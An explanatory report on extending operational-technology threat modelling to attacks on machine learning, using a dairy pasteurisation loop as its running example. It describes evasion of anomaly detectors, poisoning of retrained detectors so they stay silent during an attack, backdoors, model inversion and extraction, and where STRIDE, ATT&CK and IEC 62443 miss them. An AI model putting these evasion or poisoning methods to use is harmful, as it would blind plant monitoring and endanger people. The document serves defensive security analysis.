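# Extending threat models of operational technology to attacks on machine learning

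## Operational technology, its threat models and three attacks on machine learning

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. It runs power stations, water works, factories and railways, and manages heating and door locks in large buildings. Its main part is the industrial control system (ICS), meaning the controllers, sensors, actuators and supervisory software that keep an industrial process going. Because OT devices move, heat or release things, a fault in one can injure people or wreck machinery, whereas a fault in an office computer usually leads to lost information or time.

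Plant owners use threat models to plan their defences. A threat model is a structured description of what an attacker could target in a system, who the attacker might be, how the attack would proceed and what its consequences would be. The usual methods developed around controllers, networks and instruments. Plants have since added machine learning (ML), software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. An ML model may detect faults, estimate when a pump will wear out, or adjust the process itself.

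A machine learning (ML) component in operational technology (OT) gives attackers new ways to attack the system. They can feed a working model misleading inputs (evasion), corrupt its training data (poisoning), or work backwards from the model to its training data (model inversion). None of these attacks necessarily requires breaking into the computer that runs the model. Whether existing threat models cover them depends on how OT works, where it uses ML, and how analysts build threat models.

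### One control loop

A dairy can pasteurise milk by holding it at 72 °C for 15 seconds. A sensor in the pipe measures the temperature. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the sensor many times a minute, compares the reading with the setpoint (the target value) and works out how far to open a steam valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that changes something in the physical world. More steam warms the milk, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats.

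This loop also connects to a human-machine interface (HMI) and a historian. The HMI is a screen where an operator follows the temperature and can change the setpoint or take over by hand. The historian is a database that stores the readings, valve positions and alarms over months or years. Engineers consult it when something has gone wrong, and it often supplies training data for ML.

Every part of the loop depends on the sensor reading. If the sensor reports 75 °C while the milk is at 68 °C, the PLC closes the valve slightly, the operator sees an acceptable temperature and the historian records the wrong value. Dairies therefore fit a separate device that sends underheated milk back to the start.

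The loop also explains why OT staff have different priorities from an office IT department, where keeping data secret often comes first. A stolen temperature reading rarely hurts anyone, but a controller that stops or acts on a false value can spoil the product, damage equipment or injure someone. According to VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery makers' association, availability usually ranks above the other security objectives in industrial settings. For sensors and actuators, the guide lists integrity and availability as objectives but not confidentiality. OT equipment also stays in service for a long time because it is too specialised and expensive to replace as often as office computers, and many older devices date from a time when designers gave little thought to attackers.

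### Where machine learning sits, and how much it may do

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, a set of layers that runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies. The guidance gives example uses of AI at each Purdue level, some established and some only potential.

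| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data for models higher up |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small ready-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control (SCADA) systems, distributed control systems, HMIs | Early detection of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
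| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Maintenance forecasts from historian data, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Better workflows through AI agents and language models, joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Predictive models are the main type at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, while large language models typically work on the business side, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The list doesn't include how common each use is, but it shows that nearly every model, wherever it runs, depends on measurements that start at level 0.

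A model's level is a poor guide to what it can do to the process. An anomaly detector (a model that learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it) can run on a level 1 controller and have no power beyond the alarm. An optimiser two levels up may be rewriting setpoints all day. The more useful question is how much authority the model has. CISA and ASD's ACSC separate passive AI, whose recommendations staff can put through their normal procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which influences control directly and can let a problem escalate before operators notice it. Active AI covers two rather different arrangements, so three degrees are worth keeping apart:

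- **Advice.** The model informs a person, who decides. In the dairy, it might predict that the heat exchanger needs cleaning on Thursday.
- **Supervision.** The model chooses targets and a conventional controller carries them out. It might lower the setpoint to save steam, and the PLC would then hold the milk at the new value.
- **Direct control.** The model's output goes to the actuator. It would position the steam valve itself, in place of the PLC's control program.

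The same false reading does more damage as the model gains authority. If the model only advises, the reading may lead to an unnecessary cleaning. If it supervises the PLC, the PLC will hold the wrong temperature, though any fixed limits in the PLC still apply. Direct control removes that check too, unless engineers have put a limit between the model and the valve. Advice can still be dangerous, because operators who have come to rely on an anomaly detector may take the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. CISA and ASD's ACSC list such overreliance among the risks of AI in plants.

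### How analysts build a conventional threat model

VDMA organises threat modelling around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Its guide is for small and medium-sized manufacturers and applies the whole process to one fictional plant.

The analyst begins by listing the assets. VDMA lists eighteen, including a file server, a historian, engineering workstations, PLCs, HMIs, sensors and the fieldbus (the network that links controllers to field equipment). For each, it notes which of confidentiality, integrity and availability matter, then rates the impact of a compromise as high, medium or low on three scales, one for operations, one for money, and one for health, safety and environment. High impact on the last scale means deaths or widespread environmental damage. VDMA rates the PLC high for operations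 and medium on the other two scales, and the historian medium for operations and low on the other two.

Many teams also draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, data flows, outside parties and trust boundaries. A trust boundary marks where data pass from one party's control to another's. In the dairy, the PLC program would be a process, the historian a data store, and the stream of readings between them a data flow. The supplier who services the PLC over the internet would be an outside party, on the far side of a trust boundary. VDMA instead works from a drawing of the network, which shows which devices connect more clearly than what data they exchange.

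IEC 62443 is the international family of standards for the security of industrial automation. Under part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, the owner then splits the system into zones, which are groups of assets with shared security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled links between zones. VDMA's plant has an enterprise network, an industrial network and a buffer between them that holds the historian and the engineering workstations. A zone takes the impact level of its most critical asset. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement. VDMA provisionally rates the enterprise network as medium but grades three of its seven assets high, which by its own rule would raise the whole zone to high. The standard also includes an assessment of the conduits, which VDMA skips to keep the guide short.

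To find out what can go wrong, analysts often turn to STRIDE, a checklist of six threats:

- spoofing, or posing as another user or device
- tampering with data or code
- repudiation, where someone can deny an action because no record proves it
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

For each asset, or each element of the data flow diagram, the analyst asks which of the six STRIDE threat types could occur there. How many threats this finds depends on the analyst, and VDMA warns that analysts who rely on STRIDE alone may overlook some.

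For that reason VDMA adds ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue in which the US non-profit MITRE records what attackers do inside industrial control systems. Only some of the entries are needed for any one plant. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Model Methodology*, the analyst lists the components, technologies and types of user in scope, collects candidate techniques, and sets criteria for keeping or dropping them. The analyst then reviews the candidates with specialists, asset by asset, notes the reason for each decision, and saves the chosen techniques in a file that other tools can read. For historians, HMIs and engineering workstations, the analyst needs both the ICS catalogue and the one for enterprise IT, because attackers can treat these machines as office computers or as parts of the plant.

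Using a catalogue does not guarantee that a threat is matched to a suitable entry. VDMA files the scenario "fake or altered sensor data" under the technique Spearphishing Attachment, which is about malicious e-mail, although ATT&CK for ICS has a closer entry, Spoof Reporting Message. VDMA concedes in a footnote that the entries describe how attackers carry out threats and are not themselves threat scenarios. Its three scenarios for the historian are theft of process data, eavesdropping on the network and the use of stolen or default passwords. None involves changing the stored data, even though VDMA requires in its own inventory that nobody be able to manipulate it. VDMA deliberately limits the guide to three or four threats per asset, and an analyst with more time might well have added manipulation of the stored data.

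A threat model also needs to describe attackers. VDMA's own list ranges from unskilled users of ready-made tools, through criminals and disgruntled employees, to states. VDMA also draws on the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which groups threat events as adversarial, structural, environmental or accidental. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

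The last step is to score each scenario for likelihood and combine the result with impact. IEC 62443-3-2 gives little guidance on likelihood, so VDMA borrows a method from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of products. The analyst assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. Fewer points mean an easier attack, so a total of 0 to 9 counts as very high likelihood, 10 to 13 as high, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

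VDMA rates two scenarios in which an attacker falsifies sensor readings. An attacker who sends fake sensor data over the network needs up to a month, expert skill, public knowledge, a moderate window and standard equipment. This scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14 points on the ISO scale, just inside the medium range. Combined with the sensors' medium impact, it gives a medium risk. An attacker with local access who alters the readings needs two weeks and ordinary proficiency, which scores 2 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 9 points and gives a very high likelihood and a high risk. The physical consequence for the plant may be the same in both cases, and the ratings differ because of the estimated time and skill each attack requires.

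The rating then determines the countermeasures. High and medium-high risks get every countermeasure that ATT&CK lists for the technique, medium risks get a reduced set, and low risks get none. Afterwards, the analyst scores the scenario again to find the remaining risk. VDMA excludes safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous, because smaller firms often have none or manage them under separate rules.

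ML has only a marginal place in this example. VDMA notes that an edge device (a small computer beside the machine that processes data on the spot) can pass manipulated data to the control systems, and that losing the device would disrupt predictive maintenance and anomaly detection. The example therefore covers a model losing its data feed, but it does not list the model itself as an asset.

### Attacks on the learned component

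*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's official taxonomy, supplies the vocabulary for attacks on the model itself. The current edition dates from March 2025. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, and the predictive half covers most of the AI that runs at Purdue levels 0 to 3. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy), by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and by what the attacker knows and can control.

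**Evasion** happens after deployment. The attacker alters a trained model's inputs so that it gives the wrong output, often with a change too small for a person to notice. This requires access to the live input, but the attacker does not have to change the model. Suppose an anomaly detector computes a score s(x) from the current plant readings x and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The attacker wants a small alteration δ such that s(x + δ) < τ, although the true state of the plant should trigger an alarm. In the dairy, an intruder who has turned down the steam would alter the readings on their way to the detector until the batch looked normal.

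Much of what researchers know about evasion comes from images, where an attacker can change any pixel by any amount. Plant readings are constrained by physics, so if more milk flows into a tank than out, the level has to rise. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar difficulty in network security, where methods developed for images produced altered inputs that could not occur in real traffic. Results on images are therefore weak evidence about evasion in plants.

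**Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the training process, so that the resulting model is wrong in a useful way. The attacker needs control over some of the training data, or else over the model's parameters or the training code. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several forms:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model across the board.
- Targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen cases.
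- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misbehave whenever a particular pattern appears, and so the attacker must control live inputs as well as training data.
- Model poisoning tampers with the model directly, for instance at a supplier.

Vassilev and colleagues' industrial example is a detector of attacks on control systems. Plant behavior drifts as equipment ages and seasons change, so engineers often retrain such detectors on recent operating data. During retraining, an attacker can feed in signals that resemble those of corrupted sensors, so that the detector learns to accept them and raises no alarm during the real attack. They classify this under availability, though a detector that stays silent when the attacker needs it to would also fit their definition of an integrity violation. Detectors of this type often learn from recordings that engineers presume to be normal. The attacker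 then doesn't need to falsify labels, because any data that reaches the historian during the period chosen for training counts as normal.

Evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory is thin and comes from fields other than operational technology. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite involve a chatbot, an e-mail spam filter and a malware classification service. All three kept learning from material that outsiders could submit. A regularly retrained plant detector is exposed in the same way to the extent that an intruder can influence the measurements it learns from. Vassilev and colleagues' real-world cases of evasion come from face recognition and phishing-page detection, and none involves a plant. The phishing attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

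**Model inversion** tries to recover information about a model's training data. As Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attack reconstructs class representatives, which are typical examples of what the model has learned to recognise, but cannot recover the actual training records. They classify it as a type of data reconstruction. Some other data reconstruction attacks do recover individual records, usually under strong assumptions. In one, the attacker already holds every other record in the training set. Writers often use "inversion" for all of these attacks. The attacker needs either to query the model and see its answers or to have a copy of its parameters. Suppose a dairy has a model that identifies the product on the line from temperatures, flows and pressures. Inverting it could yield a typical profile for each product, which is close to a recipe.

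Confidentiality matters more here than it traditionally has in OT. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a model can retain short-lived process measurements in statistical form long after the plant would otherwise have discarded them, and that these measurements can reveal intellectual property and patterns of activity.

**Model extraction** and **membership inference** are also privacy attacks that work through queries. In extraction, the attacker builds a working copy of the model from its answers. A competitor with an account on a supplier's online service for predicting pump failures could copy the service this way. Research that Vassilev and colleagues cite found exact extraction impossible and even a functionally equivalent copy computationally prohibitive in the general case, so in practice the attacker builds an approximate copy. An approximate copy may be enough, because extraction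 is often a step towards another attack, such as an evasion attack that the attacker prepares offline using the copy.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it has seen, so one efficient method is to compute the model's loss (its error) on the record and conclude that the record was in the training set if the loss falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If the supplier had trained its pump service on failures from many customers, someone with a vibration record suspected to come from one plant could test whether that plant had supplied it, and so learn that its pump had failed. This example assumes that the attacker already has the record, which makes membership inference a narrower concern in industry than in medicine, where being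 in a study of patients with a rare disease reveals that a person has the disease.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these attacks becomes easier the more the attacker knows about the model, and Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by that knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the whole model but not its training data. Grey-box attacks are probably the usual case for a plant, since anyone can buy the same commercial detector and study it without the plant's data.

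White-box experiments test a system against the worst case. A successful one proves that a weakness exists, but not that a real intruder would learn enough to use it. Black-box attacks are more practical, and Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods can evade a classifier with fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also use few queries or none by training a substitute model, preparing the attack on it and transferring the attack to the target. This often works because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

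The query counts come mostly from laboratory settings where queries are easy to make and nobody monitors them. A detector inside a plant has no public interface, so an attacker has to query it by putting altered readings on a live network, and a bad guess may set off the alarm the attacker wants to avoid. A hosted service that many customers can log in to is much closer to the laboratory conditions.

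An attacker's knowledge of a model and ability to change its inputs are also separate. A former employee of the supplier may know the model in every detail but be unable to change any of the readings it uses. An intruder on the fieldbus can change those readings at will, perhaps without knowing that a model uses them.

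## What security threat models leave out

STRIDE, ATT&CK for ICS and IEC 62443 developed around attackers who gain access they should not have, for instance by using a stolen password or sending commands from an unauthorised machine. Attacks on ML often need no such access. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven ways to make an ML system fail on purpose and records whether each violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. It marks seven as not doing so, including evasion, poisoning and model inversion. The other four involve a malicious supplier, a compromised download or an ordinary software flaw. The taxonomy's examples are mostly services that take queries or contributions from outsiders, so its classifications are less certain for a detector deep inside a plant.

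A security method can fail at several points. It may have no category for an attack. It may have a suitable category but nothing that prompts the analyst to think of the attack. Or the analyst may record the attack but then choose the usual controls, which don't stop it.

STRIDE has a category for each of the three attacks. Altering inputs or training data is tampering, and inversion is information disclosure. But specialists disagree about how to classify them. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, compares each ML attack to a conventional one. It likens inputs that force a chosen wrong answer to elevation of privilege, and inputs that produce any wrong answer to a temporary denial of service. The classification affects the remedy, because an analyst who sees tampering will add integrity checks,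 while one who sees elevation of privilege will tighten permissions.

The ATT&CK for ICS entry closest to evasion covers false reporting messages, which MITRE used to list as *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020) and now files under *Unauthorized Message*. MITRE notes that attackers may report normal operation "as a form of evasion", but the entry is about deceiving operators and defenders in general, not a model. The entry closest to inversion, *Theft of Operational Information* (2020), covers design documents, schedules and similar material. MITRE catalogues training-data poisoning in ATLAS, its separate collection of attacks on AI. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a typical attack that starts with an intrusion like those on office IT networks, blinds an ML detector and finally reaches the physical process. It combines MITRE's Enterprise,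 ICS and ATLAS matrices because no single one covers the whole chain.

Ready-made selections have the same limit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defending OT with ATT&CK* draws on historical attacks and the ATT&CK matrices, so it is unlikely to include an attack that has not already occurred in a plant.

IEC 62443-3-2 requires a risk assessment but leaves the list of threats to whoever carries it out, so it neither excludes nor suggests any particular attack. VDMA found that the standard lacks technical depth on threat modelling. The standard's controls contribute more, especially the zones and conduits that admit only approved traffic.

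The table gives a judgement for each pair, based on the wording of the methods and their usual controls. It assumes competent analysts with no special training in attacks on ML.

| Attack | Method | Has a place for it? | Leads an analyst to it? | Do the usual controls stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | STRIDE | Yes, as tampering | Only for data flows on the diagram | They stop changes to data in transit, but not changes to the physical scene |
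| Evasion | ATT&CK for ICS | Partly, as false reporting messages | To false readings, but not to the model as target | They stop false senders, but not a genuine sensor with a wrong reading |
| Evasion | IEC 62443 | In general terms | No | They stop unapproved senders outside the zone |
| Poisoning | STRIDE | Yes, as tampering | Only if the diagram shows the training data | They stop unauthorised changes to stored data, but not misleading data from an approved source |
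| Poisoning | ATT&CK for ICS | Only indirectly, through false messages and historian writes | No | They stop unrecognised writers, but not an authorised export |
| Poisoning | IEC 62443 | In general terms | No | They stop unapproved connections, but not the approved export |
| Inversion | STRIDE | Yes, as information disclosure | Rarely, since a model does not look like a data store | They stop strangers, but not permitted users |
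| Inversion | ATT&CK for ICS | Partly, as theft of information | Rarely | Mostly not |
| Inversion | IEC 62443 | In general terms | No | They stop queries from outside, but not permitted ones |

### Evasion without tampering with software

Someone could warm the pipe beside the dairy's temperature sensor. The sensor would correctly report the temperature it measures, over its own connection and in the right format, while the milk a metre away stayed too cold. Any model that uses the sensor's readings would then have a wrong input, even though nobody had broken into a computer.

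*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists physical or sensor attacks as a separate group. Its examples are a changed lens filter, a photograph in front of a camera and a specially made patch beside the object the model has to classify.

MITRE's recommended controls against false reporting messages, including allowlists, network segmentation and authentication of every message, all establish who is communicating with whom. Its detection rules do the same. *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025, revised October 2026) includes a rule that looks for fabricated values from a program other than the recognised data source. For the wider category, MITRE recommends flagging messages from senders outside an approved list. The warmed sensor passes these checks because it is the recognised source and is on the list.

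STRIDE similarly tends to miss tampering with the physical scene because the data flow diagram usually begins at the sensor. An analyst could add the scene as an external entity, but in the common per-element version of STRIDE, analysts check external entities only for spoofing and repudiation, not tampering.

Conventional threat analysis covers some attacks on ML inputs. VDMA's plant analysis includes an attacker with local access who alters sensor readings, and VDMA rates that risk high without mentioning ML. Locks and a second sensor elsewhere on the pipe help whether a PLC or a model uses the reading. Conventional analysis may be nearly enough when the attacker has to stand next to the equipment. It is weaker for a camera that inspects incoming goods, because anyone who handles a crate before delivery can change what the camera records without entering the plant.

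### Poisoned records in an authorised export

Every few months the dairy's historian exports readings through the buffer network to a supplier, who retrains the anomaly detector on them. If an intruder has been altering readings before they reach the historian, the export includes the altered values. The historian accepts them from its usual source, the firewall passes an approved connection, and the supplier's server confirms that the file arrived intact. These checks cover the sender, the route and the file, but not whether the readings match the actual state of the milk.

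Strong authentication between sensor and historian would stop this intruder at the start, but not an insider who runs the process slightly outside its usual range on quiet shifts. Every record would be accurate, and the detector would learn to treat the unusual operation as normal. MITRE's detection rule would catch a cruder attack, in which an unfamiliar program overwrites historian values that came from a device. But the rule excludes actions attributable to authorised staff, such as a scheduled export.

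Conduits also give limited protection because owners mainly use them to keep threats out of the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that AI systems have no standing access back in. This sensibly closes a route for intruders, but poisoned records still leave over the approved link, and the harm comes back later in a new version of the model trained on them.

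Researchers disagree about how serious a threat data poisoning is. Marshall and colleagues called it the greatest security threat in machine learning, citing the lack of standard detection methods and the reliance on untrusted public datasets. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes that poisoning is unrealistic and often ineffective. It recommends ordinary oversight, such as checking who labels the data, or reverting to a version of the data from before poisoning became a public threat.

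Neither position fits a plant very well. A dairy that trains a model on data from its own historian does not depend on public data, so half of the case for alarm does not apply. The remedies also fit poorly, because a detector that learns from unlabelled records has no labellers to vet, and the owner can go back to clean data only if they know when the intruder arrived. The sceptics do have one strong point, which is that an intruder who can alter readings for months may have simpler ways to cause damage.

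### Inversion through permitted queries

Suppose the supplier gives a maintenance contractor an account on the dairy's product-identification model. The contractor sends more queries than the job needs and inverts the model to obtain each product's typical profile. Access control does not block this attack, because the account is valid and every query is allowed.

When Microsoft grades the severity of AI vulnerabilities, it now separates "inferential information disclosure" from ordinary leaks. The term means working out training data, model details or other users' inputs by using the model itself, for instance through its legitimate interface. A leak from a misconfigured storage account is still ordinary information disclosure. Microsoft counts an inferential flaw only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result, and grades it by the sensitivity of the data. An analyst using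 only STRIDE would tend to ask who can read the training data, find that only the supplier can, and miss the risk that others could infer it from the model.

ATT&CK for ICS helps less with this attack than with the other two. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* covers taking specifications and diagrams from databases, but not inferring them from a model. *Detection of Theft of Operational Information* (2025), also from MITRE, reports that no standard method exists for detecting such theft in general. *Operational Information Confidentiality (M0809)* suggests limiting the spread of the information or disguising it with code names, though MITRE acknowledges that this may not be feasible when engineers need the information. Analysts may not consider even the repository entry. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026)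 maps 123 greenhouse threats to ATT&CK for ICS but leaves the Collection tactic, which contains that entry, to a separate analysis of cloud services.

MITRE records that the attackers in the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland stole operational information and used it to plan their attack on OT systems. But an intruder who can copy documents has little reason to reconstruct their contents from a model. Inversion matters most when someone, such as a contractor or another customer of the same supplier, can query the model but cannot access the plant's files.

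Inversion has fairly ordinary remedies, so the weakness lies more in discovering the threat than in a lack of controls. Marshall and colleagues recommend strong access control, limits on the number of queries, and answers that contain no more than the user needs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* also treats inversion as realistic but solvable.

### Would better diagrams be enough?

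Defenders of STRIDE can argue that its six threat categories are broad enough and that the fault lies in analysts' incomplete system diagrams. If a diagram shows the PLC, the HMI and the historian but omits the training store, the model file and the update path, the analyst will not apply the categories to the missing parts.

Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, made a similar argument in response to the two Microsoft documents in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). Siva Kumar and colleagues had written that an attacker needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and objected that the attacker would need privileges to put the altered image back into the clinical store. He added that altering the image was tampering, a traditional kind of misuse. In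 his view, asking whether a team trains on data from its users amounts to asking whether the team has drawn a diagram that includes the training data.

Shostack's argument is stronger for stored and transmitted data. Once the dairy's diagram includes the training store, the model file and the update path, STRIDE leads fairly directly to corrupted records, a replaced model, a false update server and a stolen copy of the model. VDMA's network drawing doesn't show the store, file or path as separate elements, so nothing prompted its analysts to consider these attacks. Marshall and colleagues had already included training stores and the systems that host them in the scope of the threat model. Microsoft has since argued more broadly that threat modelling works only on the system as it actually operates, not on a simplified design document.

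Diagramming that system can be hard. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), the parts of an AI system increasingly sit in separate infrastructures, many of them in the cloud. A plant's analyst may never see the server where a supplier trains the detector.

Even a complete diagram does not show the three hard cases, because the warmed sensor, the true but misleading records and the contractor's queries all involve components that work as designed. Breier and colleagues offer one explanation. A model learns its behaviour from data instead of following a specification, and it has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, so an attacker may find a wrong answer without breaking any written rule. They conclude that existing risk frameworks do not extend naturally to ML. They argue this from the nature of the technology and did not test it on a plant, and the standards they discuss are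 general ones for information security.

Shostack did not expect analysts using STRIDE to find perturbation attacks, his term for evasion, without special training. In 2020 he left open whether to treat ML attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to create a new list. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) adds a second checklist for large language models. He maintains that data flow diagrams need no extension for these models, but that STRIDE "may not always respond" to their particular threats. He intends the checklist to prompt analysts, not to classify threats, because a real threat may be hard to categorize. The checklist is for companies that use language models, so it is only indirect evidence about detectors trained on plant data. It does suggest that a leading advocate of STRIDE now places the problem in the prompts analysts use rather than in the diagrams.

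### A case study from a security product

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) reported a practical example in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Clone Systems, a Cypriot security company where several of them work, was preparing its product SEUXDR for new EU rules. SEUXDR, which is not an OT product, monitors Windows, Linux and macOS computers and uses a language model to choose responses to security alerts.

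The team divided the software into four components. They used STRIDE for the dashboard, the gateway and the central manager, the OWASP Top 10 (a list of common web application risks) for the web interfaces, and ATT&CK for the agents on customers' computers. They found that none of the three covered the threats specific to the AI component: unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, escalation of privileged actions and prompt manipulation. They took these threats from the AI section of another catalogue, the Secure Controls Framework.

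This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the team ran each method on other parts of the product but not on the language model. The gap is therefore their judgement rather than a test result. Escalation of privileged actions looks much like STRIDE's elevation of privilege, and prompt manipulation could count as tampering. Model drift can occur without an attacker. The team used the ATT&CK techniques already built into the product's monitoring engine, not the ICS catalogue. The four threats include neither poisoning nor inversion.

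The study is more useful as a record of how practitioners divide up the work. The team used familiar lists for the familiar components and needed another list for the AI component. The AI component accounted for only 4 of the product's 30 risks, but its 14 controls tied for the largest set in the assessment.

### The dispute over IEC 62443

In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, published in the trade magazine Food Engineering in May 2026, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), said that those who follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasoned that zones and conduits permit only the communication that the owner explicitly allows, so the network blocks embedded AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner permits it.

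The column was mainly about who can reach AI tools and where plant data go, and Reynolds has a strong case on both. Properly enforced zones would stop a controller's built-in model from sending process data to its manufacturer's cloud. They would also stop a stranger from querying the model over the internet or delivering an update from an unapproved server, and make it much harder for an intruder in the office network to put false readings on the fieldbus.

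Food Engineering cited an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper AI access controls. These figures support the case for basic access control, but the breaches took place in business systems. The figures also provide little evidence about attacks that pass access controls.

A model cannot work without some approved links. It needs readings from sensors, training data from the historian, updates from its supplier and queries from its users, and each of these can carry an attack:

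| Approved link | What zones and conduits block | What can still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Messages from unapproved devices | Evasion through a misled or compromised sensor |
| Historian export | Unapproved connections to the historian or training server | Poisoned records |
| Supplier updates | Files from unapproved servers | A corrupted model from a compromised supplier |
| User queries | Queries from outside the permitted group | Inversion or extraction by a permitted user |

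Attacks through suppliers have a precedent in ordinary software. VDMA cites the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached thousands of organisations through a trusted update. Zones also offer little protection against an intruder already inside one. If the owner has put the sensor and the model in the same zone, there may be no conduit between them where traffic can be controlled.

*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026), published on the trade site Automation.com in July, points out that AI can cause operational harm even when nobody has compromised a controller. Corrupted historian data can distort a maintenance model, and manipulated sensor values can change its recommendations. Thermos wants owners to keep using IEC 62443, but to include data pipelines, model stores and supplier links in their architecture and to validate the AI separately.

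ISA's cybersecurity alliance, ISAGCA, has published similar advice. Vaibhav Malik's *AI and Machine Learning in Automation* names data poisoning, model theft and adversarial inputs as risks to control systems, and network segmentation is only one of its twelve measures. Another ISAGCA post tells organisations to add AI risks to their IEC 62443 risk assessments. The alliance notes that guest posts do not necessarily represent ISA's views.

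Much of the disagreement is about what following the standard means. IEC 62443 includes risk assessment as well as zones, so an owner who assesses the training data, update path and query accounts is also following it. Reynolds's conclusion is more plausible for such an owner, but it then depends on assessors knowing how attackers target ML, and his argument about blocked communication does not provide that knowledge.

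## What safety analyses leave out

VDMA left safety instrumented systems to separate rules from safety engineering, which looks for ways a process could accidentally injure people or wreck equipment. Safety engineers start from the physical process, which might make them more likely than security analysts to notice an attack such as warming the pipe beside a sensor. But their methods rely on assumptions that suit valves and relays better than trained models, and some of those assumptions fail altogether when somebody is trying to cause the accident.

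### Four methods and their assumptions

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team reviews a plant's design section by section, combining each process variable with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For "less temperature" at the dairy's heater, the team would write down possible causes (a stuck steam valve, a faulty sensor), the consequence (underheated milk) and the safeguard (the device that sends the milk back). Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components instead. Analysts list them, ask how each can fail (a steam valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and trace the consequences.

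Both methods depend on people who can list the ways things fail. Nobody can write such a list for a neural network that reads forty sensors. "Misses an upset" and "raises a false alarm" describe the effects of a failure, which is itself some pattern of readings that the network handles wrongly. Its developers may not know of the pattern until it occurs.

The most detailed safety document on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It suggests using guide words, as in HAZOP, to find failure modes in components such as the training data, the model and the learning process. It also suggests FMEA of the training process to find sources of bias. The dairy's engineers could use these methods to discover that their training data contain no winter readings,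 but they would be much less likely to discover the particular combination of readings that an attacker will look for.

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst estimates how often an upset will occur and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of whatever caused the upset.

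IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, covers safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how much it must reduce the risk. They then calculate how often random hardware faults will disable the function, assuming a stable failure rate. For design mistakes, including software errors, they rely on disciplined development and testing, which assumes that tests can cover the ways the program may behave.

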